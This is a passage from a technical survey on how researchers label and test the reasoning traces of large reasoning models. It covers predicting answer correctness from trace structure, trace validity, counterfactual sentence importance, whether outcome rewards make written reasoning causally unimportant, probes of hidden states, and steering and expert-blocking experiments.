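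The Explore label covers only the sentence that suggests an approach, while failed-step fraction uses a graph that can assign the whole attempt to an abandoned branch. Such a branch is closer in size to Schoenfeld's episodes. However, failed-step fraction can't detect the failure that interested Schoenfeld most. His students who spent twenty minutes on a useless calculation never abandoned it, so their failed-step fraction could have been zero.

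### Predicting success from a tree

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, had earlier tested predictions on traces kept out of training. They used DeepSeek-V3 to turn each trace into a tree. They first split the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", then matched each thought to a step in an outline of the solution. A thought that returns to an earlier step starts a new branch. They classed each thought's connection to the previous one as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.

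For each of five models and four benchmarks, the researchers collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, using four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. They compared a graph neural network, which learns from a tree's nodes and connections, with a logistic regression that used only response length. Guessing would score 50 percent, since half the responses were correct. The table averages the published results over the five models.

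| Benchmark | Length only | Tree | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.1% | 78.4% | 5.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% | 12.5 |

Length alone is a strong baseline for predicting whether an answer is correct in mathematics and programming. Reporting only the 78.4 percent figure, without that baseline, would make structure look far more informative than it is. The ThinkARM regression does not include a length baseline.

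Part of the remaining gain may have little to do with structure. The neural network is much more flexible than a regression on one number and could learn a more complicated relationship with length by counting the nodes. The description of the split also leaves unclear whether responses to the same problem could appear in both training and test data. If they could, the network might have learned which kinds of tree go with particular hard problems. On MMLU-Pro, it might also have learned to identify subjects in which a model often makes mistakes.

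Jiang and colleagues report that their classifier also improved accuracy when it was used to choose among several responses to one problem. Problem difficulty can't explain that result, because all the responses are to the same problem. This result and the selection test by Feng and colleagues are good evidence that the structure of a trace contains some information about correctness. Whether the eight episode labels capture that information is still unknown.

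### Sound reasoning and correct output

A trace can also be "good" whether or not its answer is correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid if its intermediate steps form a sound line of reasoning. A model can reach the right answer through an invalid trace, for example when two mistakes cancel out, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measures answer correctness and trace validity separately on grade-school mathematics.

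*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* compares 2,452 traces labelled valid with 924 labelled invalid, but these labels do not record whether the code worked. Three language models judged each trace three times, and two people decided the cases where the judges' combined confidence was low.

R1-0528's invalid traces averaged 6,609 tokens and its valid ones 3,690. When R1-Qwen3-8B generated code, 56.4 percent of its invalid traces alternated between recalling knowledge and designing a solution, compared with 15.9 percent of its valid traces. More valid traces than invalid ones went from verification to planning and back (46.6 percent against 19.6 percent).

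Some of this contrast follows from how the study defines validity. Valid traces had to progress coherently towards a solution, and the study counts "unnecessary reasoning detours" among the faults that a trace with a correct answer may still have. Judges who applied that standard would tend to mark wandering traces as invalid, so the analysis would find more wandering among invalid traces.

The study also trained a classifier to identify, from features of a trace, which of four programming tasks the trace belonged to. On traces left out of training, it reached 77 to 86 percent accuracy for the two main models. These figures don't measure how well the features predict correct answers.

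Two other experiments did measure whether the code or the predicted output was correct. Adding pattern-based advice to the prompt raised the success rate in all 16 combinations of task and model, by between 0.2 and 7.0 percentage points. The experiments did not compare this advice with general advice of similar length, so the specific patterns may not be the cause of the improvement.

In the other experiment, a program stopped a trace and prompted the model for an answer, mainly when it detected patterns typical of invalid traces. This cut token use by 30 to 69 percent and lowered the success rate by 1.2 to 7.4 points. If these patterns appeared only in attempts that were bound to fail, the success rate should have barely fallen, so some of the stopped attempts would evidently have succeeded.

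### A test on unseen problems

The ThinkARM labels are public, so other researchers could test the episode features properly without collecting new traces. The test would have four steps:

1. Divide the 100 problems into ten groups. Fit the regression on nine groups and test it on the tenth, then repeat until each group has been the test group once. All five models' traces for a problem must stay together.
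2. Fit a baseline that knows only the trace's length, which model wrote it and how hard the problem is. The other ten models in the ThinkARM collection attempted the same problems, so their success rate could serve as the measure of difficulty.
3. Add the episode shares to the baseline, and then the transitions, expressed as percentages of all the steps that leave each label.
4. Compare the accuracy of the three versions on the problems left out of fitting.

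The first step matters because if a researcher set aside 100 of the 500 traces at random, almost every one would have a trace for the same problem in the training data. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) takes a similar precaution with number puzzles. Different puzzles can share a solution, so it puts all puzzles with the same target number in the same part of the data.

Holding out whole problems isn't enough to control for difficulty, because a high Explore share could still indicate that an unseen problem is hard. That might be useful to someone who wants a warning about unreliable answers and has no other measure of difficulty. But only an improvement over the baseline would suggest that the labels reflect how well the model handled the problem.

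A follow-up study, *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026), addressed some of these weaknesses using different labels. The researchers classified the steps in seven models' traces on 3,138 mathematics problems by type of thinking, such as remembering, applying and evaluating. They also used a regression with an L1 penalty, but balanced correct and incorrect traces within each model and dataset and normalised the transitions. This prevents the regression from relying on the model's identity or the dataset to predict correctness, and reduces the effect of length. But problems within a dataset still vary in difficulty, and the researchers describe their result as a correlation with correctness.

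A second test could compare attempts at the same problem, as Feng and colleagues did. This requires many traces per problem, but the ThinkARM collection has only one from each model. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses a suitable collection, with 100 traces by Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. A researcher could take one correct and one incorrect trace for the same problem and use the regression to predict which is more likely to be correct. Guessing would succeed half the time, and the problem's difficulty couldn't help because it is the same for both traces.

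Labelling all 6,000 traces with GPT-5 would be expensive, but the small classifier that Hosseini and colleagues trained on the ThinkARM labels could do it cheaply. Its mistakes would probably make real differences harder to detect, so it would be convincing if the labels still clearly predicted correct answers. If they didn't, the labels might only have been too noisy.

For early stopping, the regression would also have to predict correctness before the trace was finished. Several ThinkARM features, including total length and the Answer share, are known only at the end. Researchers could recalculate the features from the first quarter or half of each trace and measure how accurate the regression remained.

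## Whether a label describes what the model is doing

Suppose a model is solving the rectangle problem (perimeter 20, area 24) and has wrongly concluded that the sides are 7 and 3. It writes, "Let me double-check: 2 × (7 + 3) = 20, which matches the perimeter." This sentence counts as Verify under the ThinkARM guidebook. The arithmetic is right, but the check cannot reveal the mistake, because these sides give the correct perimeter and the wrong area, 21 instead of 24.

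Someone who says that the model is "checking" here could mean three different things:

- **The sentence reads like checking.** A reader would recognise it as an attempt to test a result.
- **It works as a check.** It tests something that could be wrong, and would come out differently if it were.
- **The model used it.** The computation behind the final answer depended on the sentence.

An episode label is good evidence that a sentence reads like checking. It is also evidence that the check works, but only if the annotator has followed the solution closely enough to see what the sentence tests. The guidebook doesn't require this, and its Verify label covers both sound and unsound judgments. The annotator sees only the text, so the label isn't direct evidence of whether the model uses the check.

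A model can write text that reads like checking without checking well. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) interrupted three models as they worked on problems from the AIME 2024 competition and inserted the correct solution, worded as if the model had just written it. The models often continued at length, questioned the solution or discarded it. One model wrote that the right answer "might be correct" nearly 3,000 tokens after receiving it.

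An annotator would probably label many of these doubts Verify or Monitor, but a working check should tend to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues, who describe their work as preliminary, did not insert incorrect solutions for comparison, so the models might have doubted those more.

### Distinct vocabularies

The distinct vocabularies that Li, Fan and colleagues found under the labels are partly circular evidence of different behaviour, because GPT-5 had some of the words as cues for the labels. The label definitions also influence which other words appear under each label. For example, "coprime" and "boundary" are frequent under Analyze, and variable names and specific values are frequent under Implement. Implement requires concrete work such as a calculation, so its sentences are bound to be full of symbols and numbers. Analyze excludes calculation,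 which leaves mostly mathematical terms.

Annotators must give context priority over keywords, so an annotator who follows the guidebook does more than match words.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, give some idea of how much context can affect labels. They had GPT-5.5 label the segments of traces with six behaviours: planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection and conclusion. After a pilot, they revised their instructions to stop the model from choosing reflection based on an opening word alone. In the final labels, 29 percent of reflection segments contained no marker of doubt, and 13 percent of execution segments contained one.

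A similar count would be easy to make for ThinkARM, because its labels are public. A researcher could find every sentence that contains "maybe" and see how many have a label other than Explore. A high proportion would largely rule out the objection that the labels just follow keywords. It would not show that the model used the sentences in the way their labels suggest, since the context used to label a sentence is also text.

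### How much one sentence changes the answer

Researchers can test whether a model used a sentence by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The study used ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

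For each sentence, they did the following:

1. They let the model continue from just after the sentence 100 times and recorded the final answers.
2. They went back to just before the sentence and let the model write a new one and continue, again 100 times.
3. From this second set, they kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.
4. They compared the answers in the two sets.

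The score, which they call counterfactual importance, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ q(a) × log [ q(a) / p(a) ]

Here p(a) is the proportion of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence, and q(a) is the proportion without it. If the two proportions are the same for every answer, the score is 0. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80 percent of runs with the sentence and 40 percent without it, and otherwise answers 20. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or 0.38.

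Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, scored higher than recalled facts and calculations. But when Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer at once, calculations shifted the answers most. They suggest that earlier sentences may have determined which calculations the model would do. For example, if earlier sentences call for converting a number to binary, the model will probably do the conversion however the next sentence is worded.

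One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with the plausible answer of 20, from five digits at four bits each. Its expected accuracy fell until sentence 13, where it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The conversion gave 19, and the model identified the discrepancy, rechecked its arithmetic and eventually explained that the leading zero doesn't count.

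Bogdan and colleagues also hid individual sentences from the rest of the trace and measured how the model's predictions for later text changed. Hiding the sentence that introduced a recheck of the first answer markedly changed the predictions for the sentence about the discrepancy and for the final explanation. This is unusually good evidence that the check worked and that the model used it, although it comes from one trace. Hiding a sentence also creates a situation that never occurred in training. Across the 20 traces, the effects of hiding and resampling sentences were only weakly correlated (0.20 on average).

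These results don't translate directly into episode labels, because GPT-4o chose its labels from a different list. In that list, "uncertainty management" covers confusion, re-evaluation and proposals for alternative plans. ThinkARM would divide these among Monitor, Verify and Explore, so the label's high average can't be attributed to any one of those episodes. The list has a separate label for self-checking, but Bogdan and colleagues don't name it among the types with high counterfactual importance.

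A low score for a check would be hard to interpret. A check that finds no error usually doesn't change the answer, even if the model would have acted on an error. If the model had skipped that check, it might have made the same one a few sentences later. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98 percent of runs gave the same answer. Verify becomes more common towards the end of the ThinkARM traces, so many Verify sentences could fall in that excluded stretch, where no sentence can have much effect on the answer.

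Planting mistakes would test the Verify label more directly. Researchers could change a correct intermediate result to a wrong one, let the model continue, and count how often a later Verify sentence identifies the error and the model still reaches the correct answer. If Verify sentences did this without also rejecting correct results, they would be working as checks.

### When the answer doesn't depend on the trace

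It is also possible for a model to reach its answer with little help from any of its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how this changes when reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers. They cut each trace after every token, asked for an answer at that point, and compared its probability with the probability after the full trace:

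CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability of that answer after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of a trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is 0.18. If the probability starts at 0.85 and reaches 0.9 only at the end, CIR is about 0.003, and the reasoning has contributed almost nothing.

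Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry and matrix manipulation. CIR fell during training on 19 of them and finished below 0.1 on 18. They also scored whether a second model could get the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. That score fell on 17 tasks.

On the matrix task, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague outline of the required operations. An annotator might reasonably label this outline Plan, although the model evidently didn't need to carry out the plan in writing to get the answer.

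CIR is averaged over the whole trace, so it can be low even when the reasoning was necessary. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B typically stated its first answer 8 percent of the way through its traces on competition problems. If that answer depended entirely on the first 8 percent of the trace and its probability stayed constant afterwards, CIR would be at most about 0.06. The 0.1 threshold would therefore be misleading for long traces like those in the ThinkARM study.

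Yu and colleagues have better evidence for their own tasks. They trained the model again to answer without reasoning, and it did about as well or better on tasks where CIR and the other score had both ended below 0.15. This strongly suggests that the written reasoning wasn't needed on those tasks. But the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and had not been trained as reasoning models beforehand. CIR also rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, so a model may well depend more on its reasoning for olympiad problems.

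A little training on good worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised both scores. Rewarding the scores directly also raised them, without reducing accuracy. Two models could therefore produce traces with similar label sequences but, because of their training, depend on those traces to very different degrees.

### Finding labels in a model's internal state

Another approach is to look for the labels in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers.

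Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, trained probes to predict eight labels, such as recall, deduction and arithmetic, based on Pólya's phases. GPT-5 labelled the passages. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random passage with a given label above a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Position in the trace | Words in the passage | Hidden states |
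|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probes pick up more than cue words. They did better than classifiers that used only words, and they still scored 0.919 for Qwen3-8B on passages with vocabulary typical of a different label. Wang and colleagues report a similar advantage over word-based classifiers.

However, the word-based classifiers in these comparisons were simple, while a hidden state can reflect everything the model has read so far. GPT-5 also assigned the labels from the text, so a good enough classifier could recover them without any information about how the model reached its answer. The model can process text well enough to do this, so its hidden states may encode that a sentence is a deduction much as they would for a sentence in a textbook. Running the probes on solutions that the model didn't write would help to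 separate recognising an activity from carrying it out.

Probes also recognise steps even when they contain errors. In traces with incorrect answers, Jeong and colleagues' probes scored 0.955 on passages with a factual error and 0.971 on passages without one. If a probe for Verify behaved the same way, it would detect the useless perimeter check almost as easily as a good one.

The labels were fairly uncertain. On a sample of 84 passages, the human annotators had an agreement of 0.666 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 76 percent of the passages. Jeong and colleagues therefore treat the labels as approximate descriptions of what the text expresses, not as the truth about hidden cognitive states.

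### Changing the behaviour behind a label

Steering goes a step further by altering the hidden states and observing what the model writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label behaviours in three R1-Distill models' traces on 500 tasks. For each behaviour, they calculated a steering vector:

steering vector = average hidden state in passages with the label − average hidden state overall

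They then added the vector to the hidden states at one layer or subtracted it from them while the model worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector for backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing examples made the models do more of that behavior, and subtracting it made them do less.

This shows that the labels correspond to something inside the model that can be strengthened or weakened. But Venhoff and colleagues measured success by the share of tokens that showed each behaviour. A vector that only made the model more likely to write "Wait" could raise that share without making the model correct any more errors. They reduced this risk by avoiding early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular tokens.

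Wang and colleagues intervened on a different part of the model, its experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many of these small networks, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128. They identified the experts that the router selected more often during each behaviour, then blocked them and measured the change in length on 100 competition problems.

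| Experts blocked | Change in tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning | −22% |
| Reflection | +5% |
| Restatement | +1% |
| Execution | +52% |

Blocking the reflection experts did not reduce checking, although one might expect it to. In one example, the model expressed three doubts instead of seven but still rechecked its answer four times. Blocking the planning experts cut the rechecks to two. Wang and colleagues explain that each round of checking starts with a plan, and that with the planning experts blocked, the model still plans but is more likely to plan to finish.

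Wang and colleagues blocked twice as many planning experts as reflection experts in that example, so the comparison isn't quite even. But blocking random experts usually made responses longer, which suggests that the choice of experts matters. They also caution that an expert's association with a behaviour doesn't show what the expert controls.

The names of the labels also affect how a result is interpreted. Wang and colleagues count "Let me check again" as the start of a new plan, but the ThinkARM guidebook lists the same phrase as a cue for Verify. Under ThinkARM's labels, some of their planning experts might have been Verify experts, and the finding that blocking them reduced checking would have been much less surprising. Wang and colleagues do not report agreement with human annotators, and they say the boundary between planning and reflection is often ambiguous.

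None of these studies used Schoenfeld's episodes, and their labels match ThinkARM's only roughly:

| Study | Closest to Verify | Closest to Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Self-checking | Uncertainty management |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Example testing, in part | Backtracking, in part |
| Jeong and colleagues | None of the eight | None of the eight |
| Wang and colleagues | Reflection, and some planning | Planning |

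Their success makes it likely that probes could also learn the episode labels. That would show that the model's hidden states differ between the kinds of sentence defined in the guidebook. It wouldn't show that eight is the right number of labels or that the boundaries between them are in the right places, because a probe can learn many different ways of sorting the same text. For example, Jeong and colleagues' labels separate algebra from arithmetic, while ThinkARM puts both under Implement.

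Researchers could learn more from a steering vector for Verify by testing it on traces with planted mistakes. If adding the vector produced more Verify sentences but the model caught no more of the mistakes, the vector would have changed only how the trace reads.
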